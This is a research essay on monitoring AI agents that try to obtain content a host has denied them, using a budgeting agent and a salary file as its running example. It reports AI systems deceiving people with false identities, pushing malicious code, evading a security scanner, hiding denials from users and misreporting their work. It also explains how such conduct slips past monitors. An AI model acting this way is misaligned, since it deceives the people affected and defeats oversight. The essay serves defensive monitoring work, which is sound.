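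The advantage of training depends on having enough examples. *An Expanded Synthetic Conversation Dataset for Multi-Turn Smishing Detection* (Lochstampfor and Roy, 2026) compared Longformer, a language model, with a classifier that counts words. Both were trained on the same data to predict how a scam conversation ended. The word-counting classifier did better with 3,201 conversations. With 10,985, Longformer did better, but only by 79.7% to 78.4%. For a company with a few dozen examples of agents asking for denied content, training may not be worth the trouble.

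A strong general model may not need training for this task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had none, but in the rental conversations of Xu and colleagues it intervened in 96.3% of the scams, always before the harmful request, and in only 1.7% of the legitimate conversations. The other four models ranged from Qwen2.5-7B, which never intervened, to GPT-4o, which intervened in 55.4% of the scams and 20% of the legitimate conversations. Llama 3.1-8B reacted partly to tone, intervening in 17.5% of scams with neutral wording and 32.5% of those with typically suspicious wording. A small model like that would be poor at monitoring a budgeting agent, whose emails are polite and businesslike.

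Some high detection scores come from tests with easy harmless examples. Adnan, Manjunath and Khare (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory*, report that their system caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 harmless conversations. But 135 of the harmless conversations came from ordinary dialogue collections, and only 15 were written to resemble scams. In a finance department, most harmless conversations would be of the second kind, since most messages there mention money. Checks on the whole conversation, rather than single messages, caught 94 of the 126 scams.

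A monitor that judges actions one at a time can miss agents working together, and better models may not fix this. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, a monitor running GPT-5 Nano and a similar guardian agent each cut a compromised coding agent's success rate by 60 percentage points, but neither gave measurable protection against agents that secretly worked together. Two cooperating agents could likewise split a request for forty salaries into questions that each look too small to matter.

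None of these datasets contains an agent asking a colleague for a file that a system has just denied it. The closest are conversations with scammers, who are strangers and usually lie, whereas the budgeting agent does work with the payroll clerk and has a real budget to finish. Xu and colleagues' design would suit a test of this case. They wrote each rental case in 15 versions, changing the underlying problem and the tone separately, so that a model couldn't succeed by reacting to suspicious words. The new test could take one denied file and vary whether the message asks for all of it, part of it, a summary or something else on the same subject, then write each version as an instruction, a polite question and a hint.

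## How can a monitor spot a false story or an unmentioned denial?

The budgeting agent gives a false reason, "annual pay review", in the HR form. The head of HR can't tell from the form that the reason is false, but a monitor can if it has also read the finance manager's original request, which was for a budget.

The email to the payroll clerk gives a monitor less evidence, because it leaves out the denial but contains no false statement.

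### Pretexting among people

*Pretexting* means getting information from someone by using a false identity, purpose or circumstance. Private investigators and data brokers used to phone banks and pose as customers who had lost their account details. The US Congress banned this in the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. The Act forbids anyone to obtain a customer's information from a financial institution by making false statements to its staff or to the customer, or by producing a document they know to be forged or stolen. It also forbids asking someone else to get the information, knowing that they will use such methods.

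The Act protects bank customers and doesn't cover engineers' salaries. It targets false statements, so a caller who didn't mention that another branch had already said no would probably be much harder to prosecute.

Pretexts also work in formal requests. The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, lets people ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. In 2019, the researcher James Pavur sent such requests to about 150 companies in the name of Casey Knerr, his fiancée and co-author, with her consent. Of the 83 that held data about Knerr, about a quarter sent it without checking who was asking.

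Requiring identity documents solves only part of the problem. Lauradoux (2022), in *Can Authoritative Governments Abuse the Right to Access?*, notes that someone with access to government resources can forge official documents or reuse copies of real ones. *GDPR* (2020), which followed access requests through every step, found that some companies checked identity very well and then sent the data as plain text. The same company could also return different amounts of data depending on which legal right the request relied on. The HR form may similarly return different amounts of data depending on the stated purpose, such as names for "annual pay review" but only a total for "budget".

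A company that receives such a request has little evidence beyond the request itself. A monitor in the sender's own host is much better able to spot a false story or an unmentioned denial, because it can read what the sender was doing before it made the request.

### Checking each claim against the record

The monitor first lists the claims in the message, including any that a signature or subject line implies. It then looks for entries in the trajectory that are relevant to each claim and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. Unsettled claims need a check outside the session.

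Suppose that the budgeting agent writes this to the payroll clerk after the denial:

"Hi, this is Dana in Finance. I need the engineering salaries for the annual pay review, and my manager has approved this. I had the file last month but the link is broken now. Could you send it by noon? Otherwise the review will slip."

| Claim | What the session contains | Result | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
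| The sender is Dana in Finance | The host's entry for the sender, the budgeting agent | Contradicted | Already settled |
| The manager approved the request | No approval from anyone | Unsettled | Asking the manager |
| The salaries are for the pay review | A request for a budget | Contradicted | Already settled |
| The review will slip after noon | No deadline | Unsettled | HR's calendar |
| The sender had the file last month | Nothing about last month | Unsettled | The file server's access log |
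| The link is broken | A denial under company policy | Contradicted | Already settled |

The identity check doesn't need a language model, since the host can identify which agent is sending the message. But many assistants write from their user's mailbox and sign with the user's name, often with permission. The operator has to decide whether to allow this, or the monitor will either flag a large share of ordinary email or ignore false names.

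Claims of authority are the most important to check and the hardest to settle from the record. If the monitor finds no approval in the session, the manager may still have given one by phone. How much the missing approval counts depends on how often real approvals leave a trace:

r = P(no trace | approved) / P(no trace | not approved)

The bottom of the fraction is about 1, because an approval that never happened leaves no trace. As an invented example, suppose the monitor starts out thinking it equally likely that the manager did or didn't approve. If nine in ten approvals leave a trace in the session, r is 0.1, and finding no trace lowers the chance that the approval is real from 50% to about 9%. If only two in ten leave a trace, r is 0.8, and the chance falls only to about 44%. A company can therefore make the monitor much better at spotting false claims of approval, without changing the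 monitor itself, by requiring people to give approvals through a channel that the host logs.

A real approval may also come from the wrong person. The finance manager can't release the salaries, so "my manager has approved this" could be true and still not justify sending them. The monitor should check the approver against the list it uses for addressees, which records who can release what.

To check the purpose an agent gives for its request, the monitor compares it with the task the user set. The wording doesn't have to match. If the task is to draft a budget, "to check the department's pay total" fairly describes one part of it, but "annual pay review" is a different job with a different owner. Tasks also change during a session, so the monitor needs the user's later messages as well as the first one.

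Urgent wording is seldom clearly false. "By noon" only expresses a wish, and office workers write it all the time, but if the agent adds "otherwise the review will slip," the monitor can compare that claim with any deadline the user gave. An invented deadline is weak evidence by itself. It deserves more weight when the agent also claims to have approval, since Zhang and Yang's simulated agents got a lot of private information from other agents by combining the two.

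If an agent claims that it had access before the session, the file server's log is usually where to check. Even a true claim doesn't do much to justify the request, because the company may have withdrawn the access on purpose. An agent may also say "the link is broken", which presents a denial as a technical fault. A clerk who believes this will think that sending a copy is just helping a colleague with an IT problem. The monitor can check this claim against the tool result. But if the host returned only "error", the agent may have honestly misread a denial as a fault, and the operator should fix the host's message first.

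### False identities in tests

A well-known early case of an agent using a pretext comes from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker helped. The testers had asked the model to reason out loud, and it had written that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse, so a monitor reading that reasoning could easily have spotted the lie.

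A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, during hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of the runs agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

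*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Mythos 5's instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. After its permitted attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project that it believed one of the test machines used. It then created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting the code. It told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

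A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. The bad instructions explain only part of the behaviour, because in some runs the agent acted this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone or to avoid social engineering, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

GPT-4 was trying to get a puzzle solved, and Mythos 5 was trying to get code accepted. Neither was asking for a denied record, so the cases don't show how often an agent would give a false story after a host denied it a salary file. But the pattern is uncomfortably close, because both agents hit an obstacle, found a person who could remove it, and gave that person a false account of who was asking.

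The AISI case also shows why a monitor needs the trajectory to check identities. The maintainer saw what looked like several people who wanted the code accepted, but the trajectory showed one agent creating the accounts. AISI had no live monitor during the exercise, and its security team noticed only because the agent was sending traffic through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

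Even a full trajectory may not show a false identity that an earlier session set up. One agent in the exercise left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A later run's record might show only an agent signing in to an existing account. A host can keep a list of the accounts its agents may use and treat any other account as suspect.

Other models do similar things in simulation. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also created fake identities, and carried out supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors. In AISI's longer follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges. Claude Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs but tried to deliver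 malicious code in only 8%. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60%, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and GPT-6 Astra in 32%.

The improvement in Anthropic's newer models may be partly an effect of the test, because those models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

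### When the agent's notes repeat the false story

Mythos 5 could tell that its own accounts were fake because it had just made them, but in its reasoning it wrongly called the people it was targeting "personas", meaning characters in the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that when the host condensed the session to save space, the summary also used words like "persona" and "sim" for real people and real parts of the internet. A monitor that checked "this maintainer is part of the exercise" against the summary would have marked the claim as supported.

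A monitor should count as evidence only what the agent didn't write: the user's messages, tool results, and the host's log. Even tool results need care, because they can include things the agent wrote earlier. For example, Mythos 5 occasionally cited its own posts on the project's page as a sign that the maintainer was simulated.

The researchers collected 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human developers who use such assistants have these files too, so finding one isn't evidence that the maintainer is simulated. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They read this imbalance as a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue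 the task.

A budgeting agent could reason the same way and write, "The manager asked for a complete budget, which requires salaries, so the manager has in effect approved access." Its email to the clerk would then claim an approval that never happened. A monitor that read the reasoning would find a justification and no sign of a lie, so it has to look for the approval itself. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would likely not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model justified its actions with invalid reasoning.

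A monitor also can't rely on the agent to acknowledge harm in its reasoning. Models reasoned explicitly about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs where they attacked, depending on the model. GPT-4's open plan in 2023 to make up an excuse is a poor guide to what a monitor will find now.

One experiment in the follow-up suggests another kind of check. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the session just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added between 0 and 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, and separately asked it about the situation. With about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed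 "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

An operator could use this gap to check an email that claims an approval. Before sending the email, the host could ask a copy of the agent outside the task, "Has anyone with authority to release these salaries approved this request?" The copy's answer may be more honest than the email. I would not rely on this check alone, because Mythos 5 often answered wrongly when it had few clarifications, and for some models the gap nearly disappeared when the researchers changed the question. All of these results also come from hacking exercises.

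### When every sentence is true

When an agent doesn't mention a denial, the monitor has no false claim to disprove. It can easily confirm that the host denied access to the salary file and that the email doesn't mention the denial. But most emails leave out most of what happened in a session, and nearly all of those omissions are harmless, so the monitor also has to determine whether this one matters.

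A workable test is to ask whether the addressee would probably answer differently if the message disclosed the denial. In symbols, the omission matters if

d = P(release | message) − P(release | message + denial)

is large. To estimate d, the monitor can give a language model the addressee's role and the company's rules, show it the message, and ask what the addressee would do. It then asks again with one sentence about the denial added.

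Here are two versions of the email to the payroll clerk:

- "Hi, I'm putting together the engineering budget. Could you send me each engineer's current salary by noon?"
- "Hi, I'm putting together the engineering budget. The system denied me the engineering salary file under company policy. Could you send me each engineer's current salary by noon?"

A clerk who gets the email without the denial might well send the figures, but with the denial included, the request sounds almost absurd, and a sensible clerk would ask who had approved it. If including the denial hypothetically lowers the chance of release from 80% to 15%, d is 65 percentage points, and most of the original chance of release depended on the omission.

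If the agent had asked the clerk only for the date of the next payroll run, the added sentence would puzzle the clerk, who would still give the date. The agent can also leave out a real fault, such as a busy disk, because a clerk who knew about it would send the file just as readily.

For this test, the monitor should predict what an addressee who knows the company's rules and tries to follow them would do. A careless addressee might send the salaries whether or not they knew about the denial, so d would be close to zero and the omission would look harmless. Some people are this careless, and some agents might be too, judging by the specialists in Ma and colleagues' simulated company, which never asked what the requester could see. American securities law similarly treats an omitted fact as material if a *reasonable* shareholder would probably have thought it important.

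The head of HR may already know that the agent has no access to salaries, in which case leaving out the denial wouldn't matter. It would matter a great deal if the head of HR manages dozens of access rules and has forgotten this one. It is safer for the agent to always mention the denial, which takes about ten words.

An exception is when the denial is itself confidential, for instance because the file's name reveals planned redundancies. An agent that tells a clerk which file it couldn't open leaks that information, even though it is trying to be honest. It should instead raise the denial with someone who is allowed to know that the file exists.

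### Half-disclosures and innocent omissions

Some messages mention the problem but not the denial. "I don't have access to the salary file" is true, but a reader may think that nobody has set up the access yet. "I can't open the salary file" sounds even more like a technical fault. The monitor can apply the same test by replacing the vague phrase with the actual wording of the denial and asking whether the answer would change, as the clerk's probably would.

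An agent can also leave out a denial innocently. It may be keeping the email short, or the denial may have been missing from its prompt or looked like a fault. The monitor should flag the message either way, but the reason affects what the operator should conclude about the agent.

The host's records can settle part of this, because they contain the exact text the model received before it wrote the email. If the denial wasn't in that text, the agent couldn't have mentioned it. If it was, the monitor can check what the agent told other people. An agent that reported the denial to the finance manager but left it out of an email to payroll a minute later clearly had the information. That doesn't prove the agent meant to deceive, since it may have thought the payroll clerk didn't need to know. The omission is much harder to excuse if the agent repeats it after the host has told it to disclose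 the denial.

Instructions can reduce innocent omissions, which leaves fewer for a monitor to sort out. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Whether the tool's response signalled the failure explained nearly all of the variation. None of the nine production prompts the paper audited told the agent what to do in this situation. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers to about a tenth and left a marker in the output that a simple text search can find.

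The study examined failed tools, not requests to colleagues, but the remedy should be easy to adapt. An operator could instruct the agent to begin any request for denied content with a fixed phrase, such as "Access denied by policy". The monitor could then search for that phrase and use a language model only for messages that ask for the content without the phrase.

### What the agent tells its user afterwards

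An agent may also leave the denial out of its final report to the user, which gives the monitor another sign to look for. In Lian and colleagues' test with real software, gpt-4o-mini got round the denial and put the customer list in the vendor's folder in nine runs. In all nine, it told the user that the job was done and never mentioned the denial or the policy. A typical reply said that the vendor could pick up the file that night.

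In the runs without advice, the same model stopped and openly told the user that the organisation's policy forbade the move. Gpt-6-luna also stopped in a run with advice, told the user that policy blocked the transfer, and added that it had not copied the file by another method. Perhaps models mention a denial mainly to explain a failure, and leave it out when they succeed because there is no failure to explain. If so, monitors most need to check reports of success.

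This complicates the finding in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* that agents report a failure honestly when the system reports it to them. Gpt-4o-mini received an explicit denial in all nine runs. A clear signal may be enough to get an honest report only when the agent hasn't found another way to finish the task.

An agent can also wrongly report that an action failed. In one run, gpt-6-luna copied the customer list into the vendor's folder and then told the user that it could not place the file there. The user would have concluded that the vendor had received nothing. A monitor that relied on reports of failure would have missed the copy, even though the tool calls clearly showed it.

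These are only a few runs in a single scenario, but broader tests have also found agents hiding failures. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 agents on simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments that prevented them from working normally. All 11 sometimes hid failures or claimed to have done things they hadn't, though no attacker or user encouraged them to. The models are from 2025, so current rates may be lower.

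For denied files, the check on the final report is fairly simple. The monitor looks in the report for each denial from the session. It flags the report if a denial is missing and the report either claims success at what the host denied or uses information the host withheld. Suppose the payroll clerk answered the budgeting agent's email, and the agent then tells the finance manager, "The engineering budget is ready, with current salaries for all forty engineers." That sentence is true, but it doesn't tell the manager that the host had denied the agent those salaries or that they came from a clerk.

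## How much of the session must the monitor see?

Suppose the budgeting agent writes to a payroll clerk, "Hi, could you send me a copy of the engineering cost file?" Whether the operator should worry about this message depends on what happened before it.

| Earlier in the session | What the message is | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read the file but can't find it | An ordinary question to a colleague | Deliver it |
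| The file server crashed | A sensible way to recover from a fault | Deliver it |
| The host denied the file under company policy | A request for denied content that omits the denial | Raise an alert |

A message-level monitor receives the same sentence in all three cases, so it has to give them the same score. If its threshold is low enough to flag the request made after a denial, it will also flag the two harmless ones. A better model wouldn't help, because the sentence doesn't contain the information needed to tell the cases apart.

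A trajectory-level monitor can tell the cases apart, but it may not need the whole session. It most needs to see that the host denied the file, rather than a vaguer sign that something went wrong.

### The denial record

A denial record is a list, kept by the host, of what it has denied to an agent. The monitor compares each outgoing message with this list, so it doesn't have to find one denial among hundreds of tool results. The host keeps the list outside the model's prompt, so the entries also survive when the host condenses a long session. For the salary file, an entry could look like this:

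| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | Current base salary of each engineer, by name, in any file or wording |
| Reason | Company policy on individual pay |
| Time | Monday, 10:42 |
| Scope | The budgeting agent and any agent working for it, until the policy changes |
| Who may lift it | The head of HR |

The content field can be too narrow or too broad. If it named only the file, the monitor would miss a request for the same figures in an email, while a field covering "anything about engineering pay" would flag a request for last year's total, which the agent is allowed to have. Entries that are too broad would also block acceptable ways to continue after a denial. When OpenAI used Auto-review internally, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials.

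Ordinary security logs often omit denials. *Causality Laundering* (2026) criticises the common assumption that a denied call is harmless because nothing ran and no data came back. An agent that receives "permission denied" instead of "file not found" has learned that the file exists, and can email that fact to somebody. A system that only traces data from successful calls finds no link between the denied call and the email. It would also find no link between the denied request for the salary file and the message to the payroll clerk, since that message contains nothing from the file.

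In *ClawSentry*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a working record of this kind for coding agents. Their software stores short descriptions of what it has denied in a session and consults them before most of its other checks. It handles exact repeats by rule. When it is unsure whether a new action repeats a denied one, a language model classifies the action as a follow-up or not, but can't decide what happens next. In a 60-case test with malicious add-ons, removing this memory raised the attacks' success rate from 12.7% to 19.3%, a difference of about four attacks, so the evidence is modest.

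ClawSentry's denial records last for one session. That is long enough for tool calls, since an agent usually tries another tool within seconds, but too short for messages. The payroll clerk may answer tomorrow, and the agent may ask again in a new session next week. A denial that enforces a policy should probably stay on record as long as the policy applies. Some denials need an end date, for instance when nobody may see the quarterly results until they are published.

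Old entries will cause false alarms if the agent's permissions have since changed. The host can avoid most of these by checking the original call against the current policy before raising an alert. If the agent could now open the file, the entry is out of date.

### When somebody lifts the denial

Suppose the head of HR lets the agent have the average salary in each grade. The host shouldn't delete the whole denial, because the agent still may not have individual salaries. If N is the denied content and G is the content that someone with authority has since released, the monitor should keep looking for requests for

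N \ G,

meaning everything in N that isn't also in G.

A grant therefore needs the same fields as a denial, including how long it lasts. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Similarly, the head of HR could release the averages for this budget only or for every budget this year.

Letting a language model infer what a grant covers is risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of a human. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that the model had approved. In most of them, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, not to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to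 fix this by changing the model's instructions, but every change did more harm than good. If the host stores exactly what the head of HR released, the monitor has much less to interpret.

The host also has to decide which sources it will accept grants from. ClawSentry accepts them only through the operator's channels, so an attacker can't widen the agent's permissions by planting text. If a clerk replied to the budgeting agent that "HR is fine with it," the reply wouldn't count as a grant until HR confirmed it in a system the agent can't write to.

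*ClawMMU* (2026) is stricter about permissions that an owner grants in advance, such as permission to pay the rent every month. They apply only if no untrusted content has entered the context that led to the action. Otherwise, the owner has to approve the exact call. A standing permission to request pay data would therefore not cover a request the agent made after reading a stranger's email.

### Binding the effect

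The idea behind a denial record is that a denial should outlast the call that triggered it. Lian and colleagues state this formally. Write Dₜ for every effect that the host has ruled out by step t. Their requirement, which they call *effect-level denial*, is that for every call c that the host runs after step t,

effects(c) ∩ Dₜ = ∅.

That is, none of the call's effects may be on the denied list.

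They tried a policy of this kind in their test with real software, where an agent had to put a customer list in a vendor's folder. When the host's rule covered every tool that could write to the folder, the list never got there in 60 runs. The agents still kept trying: after a denial that included advice about another tool, gpt-4o-mini tried to copy the file in all ten runs, and the host blocked it each time.

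Lian and colleagues define effect-level denial for actions. The following version for information is an adaptation that isn't in their paper, and nobody seems to have tested it. Let Nₜ be the information that the host has denied the agent up to step t and that nobody with authority has since released. Two rules then apply to everything after step t:

- **Requests:** if a message asks for anything in Nₜ, it must be a transparent request.
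- **Deliveries:** if a reply contains anything in Nₜ, the host withholds it from the agent until someone with authority to release approves.

The rule for requests has an exception because a host that blocked every request for denied content would also block an honest message to the head of HR.

The rule for deliveries covers hints that the monitor failed to recognise as requests. If the clerk responds to "the pay lines in my budget are still blank" by sending the salaries, the host can still keep them from the agent. But to do this, the host has to read everything people send the agent, and the clerk has already put the salaries in an email.

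### How well the defences worked

Lian and colleagues tested several defences on four of their models in all 43 scenarios, with 11,352 runs in total. The message about the failed call always included advice about another tool unless the defence removed it. The table gives the bypass rate for the 24 high-risk scenarios and the recovery rate after faults for the 35 ordinary requests.

| Defence | High-risk bypass (%) | Recovery (%) |
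|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 83 |
| Remove advice from all failures | 18 | 34 |
| Remove advice from denials only | 18 | 82 |
| Instruct the agent not to bypass denials | 39 | 71 |
| Label the denial and state its scope | 44 | 77 |
| Guard agent | 7 | 9 |
| Memory of denied effects | 0 | 81 |
| Memory, and no advice in denials | 0 | 82 |

Removing the advice from denials prevented most bypasses and hardly affected recovery. The remaining bypasses (18%) came from agents that found the second tool by themselves. Removing the advice from faults as well gained nothing and left many agents stuck, because they need it when a tool breaks.

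With the memory, the host stores each denied effect and refuses any later call that would produce it. The researchers point out that a bypass rate of zero follows from this design, since their test software could recognise every denied effect. The more useful result is that the memory never refused a call in the 516 runs with a fault. After a denial, it refused a call in 61% of runs when the advice was present, but in only 15% when the host had removed the advice.

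The guard agent was a second language model that read the whole conversation and approved or blocked each call after the first one failed. Its instructions allowed switching tools after a fault, but it blocked 88% of the calls it reviewed after a fault and 90% of those it reviewed after a denial. The guard was gpt-4o-mini, which was also poor at distinguishing faults from denials when it acted as the agent, so a stronger model might do better. But reading the whole session isn't enough if the monitor can't tell which event matters.

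Labelling the denial helped only some models. It lowered gpt-6-luna's high-risk bypass rate from 72% to 26% but left gpt-4o-mini's at 96%. It also made gpt-6-luna answer its user in text after 73% of denials, up from 24%, perhaps sometimes to ask for help.

These defences were built for tool calls, and the researchers didn't test them on messages. An agent that can't get round a denial with its tools can still send email, so blocking the tools could make it ask colleagues more often. A memory that covered messages would also do worse than zero, because recognising a request in an email is much less certain than checking a tool's arguments.

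A denial can still offer advice without pointing to another tool. *SecureClaw* (2026) picks its denial messages from fixed templates, which give a reason code and a safe next step, such as asking the user for approval or drafting a message instead of sending it.

### Choosing what to show the monitor

Anthropic found that showing a monitor more of the session can make it worse. The model that checks Claude Code's actions reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent says and everything its tools return, partly so that neither the agent nor a planted instruction can lead the model to approve something it shouldn't. When Anthropic put this material back, the model did worse on a test set of real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The model let the fewest dangerous actions through when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked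 things the user had clearly asked for.

This view leaves out denials, since they normally reach the agent as tool results. OpenAI's Auto-review includes relevant tool results, along with the user's messages and the agent's visible updates, but it also reads what the agent says about its own actions. With a denial record, the host can avoid this choice by giving the monitor the user's messages, the agent's calls and outgoing messages, and the list of denials and grants, without the other tool results.

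Showing the monitor only a short part of the session also helps because some monitors are less accurate on long sessions. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on sessions of up to 64 turns. Two were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session scores did not predict the drop. An operator should therefore test a monitor on sessions as long as the ones it will read.

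This short view doesn't contain enough evidence to check whether a story is false, because the monitor may need a tool result to disprove a claim like "the link is broken". The operator could show the monitor the short view for every message and add the relevant parts of the session only when a message asks for denied content.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Long sessions also give an agent more time to get past a block. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and used internally. When it hit a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

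In one case, the model, while working on a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to get them from the system that evaluated the submissions. A security scanner blocked the attempt, and the model then tried to evade the scanner. It said openly that it was doing this, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

The private solutions resemble the salary file, except that the model used its own tools and asked nobody. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. The company also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, which is another reason not to rely on an agent to remember a denial from hours earlier.

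OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and built a trajectory-level monitor. The monitor checks the session as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alert was a mistake.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks.

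This is encouraging, but it is hard to tell how good the monitor is. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the replay used the kinds of failure that had prompted the safeguards. The model also didn't necessarily repeat the same bad action in each replay, because its behaviour varies and OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations exactly. Whether a missed case counts as "low severity" also depends on what the operator is protecting. In one missed case, the model tried, without good reason and without success, to get into other employees' computing environments. A company worried about its salary data might take that more seriously.

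### Requests split into parts

An agent can also obtain denied content by combining the answers to several requests that are each acceptable. Suppose the budgeting agent is allowed to see pay totals but not individual salaries. It asks the payroll clerk for the total pay of all forty engineers, which is $4,000,000. It then asks a finance analyst for the total without the principal engineer, which is $3,820,000. Neither answer contains anyone's salary, but the difference between them is the principal engineer's pay, $180,000.

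To catch this, the monitor has to consider what the answers reveal together, as well as whether each request overlaps with the denied content. It needs a list of what the agent has already requested from every person or other agent. The agent may not be planning to extract anything, since both totals could be useful in a budget, so the monitor should treat the combination as a reason to check, not as proof of intent.

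The parts can also be spread over time. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) points out that most guardrails judge each message with no memory of earlier sessions or of other agents. In one example, an agent carries out a theft over four sessions. It lists files, reads a configuration file, summarises the credentials and sends a "report" to an outside address. If the host keeps no record after a session ends, each session looks like routine work.

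Separate agents or accounts create the same gap. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes an attacker who creates many accounts and gives each one a harmless-looking piece of a hacking task. A company's own agents could do something similar by accident if the host denies the salaries to the budgeting agent and a recruitment agent working for the same manager then asks for them. The denial record should therefore cover the task and the user as well as the agent, and each handoff should include the requester's identity.

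Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested whether it helps to track how much an agent discloses in total. An agent running Qwen3-30B shared a user's calendar information. Each disclosure was permissible alone, but the user had consented to only a limited total. With no guard, the agent went over the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each action with the agent's stated purpose made almost no difference (20 of 60). A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every overrun and blocked nothing in 120 harmless control runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never went over the limit even without a guard.

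The experiment was about an agent giving out information, but a running total should work for requests too, as long as the host can recognise what the agent is asking for each time.

### What no single session can show

Pandey and colleagues also prove that a monitor cannot detect some violations even if it reads an entire session. In their example, an assistant may tell people when its user is free but may not let the reasons for busy slots influence what it offers. It offers 10 o'clock in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and 11 o'clock in a run where the same slot is a confidential interview. Both times were free in both runs, so each offer is acceptable by itself and the violation can be found only by comparing the runs.

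The rule that the assistant breaks can be written as a condition on any two runs a and b:

if task(a) = task(b) and allowed(a) = allowed(b), then output(a) = output(b),

where "allowed" is the information that the agent may use for its purpose. The output may not change just because something else did.

A single run can't break the rule, because comparing it with itself always gives the same output. So a monitor that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, and therefore misses every violation of this kind, however good its model is.

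Nine language models acting as judges behaved much as the theorem predicts. When they reviewed each action separately, eight blocked none of the violating runs, and the ninth blocked about as many harmless runs as violating ones. When they reviewed both runs together, eight flagged the violation in all 30 tests, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

This theorem matters less for catching requests than for checking whether the agent used denied information. A host can store traces of both the denial and the request, so a monitor with a good record can connect them. But suppose the agent has somehow obtained the salaries, and tells the finance manager that it estimated the budget from last year's total. An auditor can't tell from one budget whether the salaries influenced the estimate. The auditor would have to run the agent again with the same total and different salaries, and see whether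 the budget changed.

The alternatives are to accept false alarms, for example by blocking any budget the agent writes after seeing the salaries, or to start a new agent that hasn't seen the salaries and have it write the budget.

### The people whose messages the monitor reads

The more of the session the monitor sees, the more messages it collects from people who didn't choose to work with an agent. The payroll clerk's reply might mention a colleague's sick leave, and the engineers whose pay is being discussed aren't in the conversation. Storing all of this in one log also creates another place where someone could steal or misuse it.

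Linking sessions also produces a list of denials and requests that shows which employees' agents keep asking for which information. A manager could use this list to judge the employees. People might then stop making requests through the proper channel, because those requests mention denials most clearly.

However, a host that stores nothing can't connect Monday's denial with Tuesday's email. The monitor must make that connection to protect the engineers' privacy, which involves reading other people's messages.

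Most of the useful information is short, so the host doesn't need to store much sensitive data. If an agent is denied salary data, the denial record needs a description of the data but not the figures. To detect split requests, the host can keep an entry such as "pay total, all engineers, asked of payroll" and delete the email after a few days unless it led to an alert. Even a description can be sensitive, such as "list of planned redundancies", so few people should be able to browse the record.

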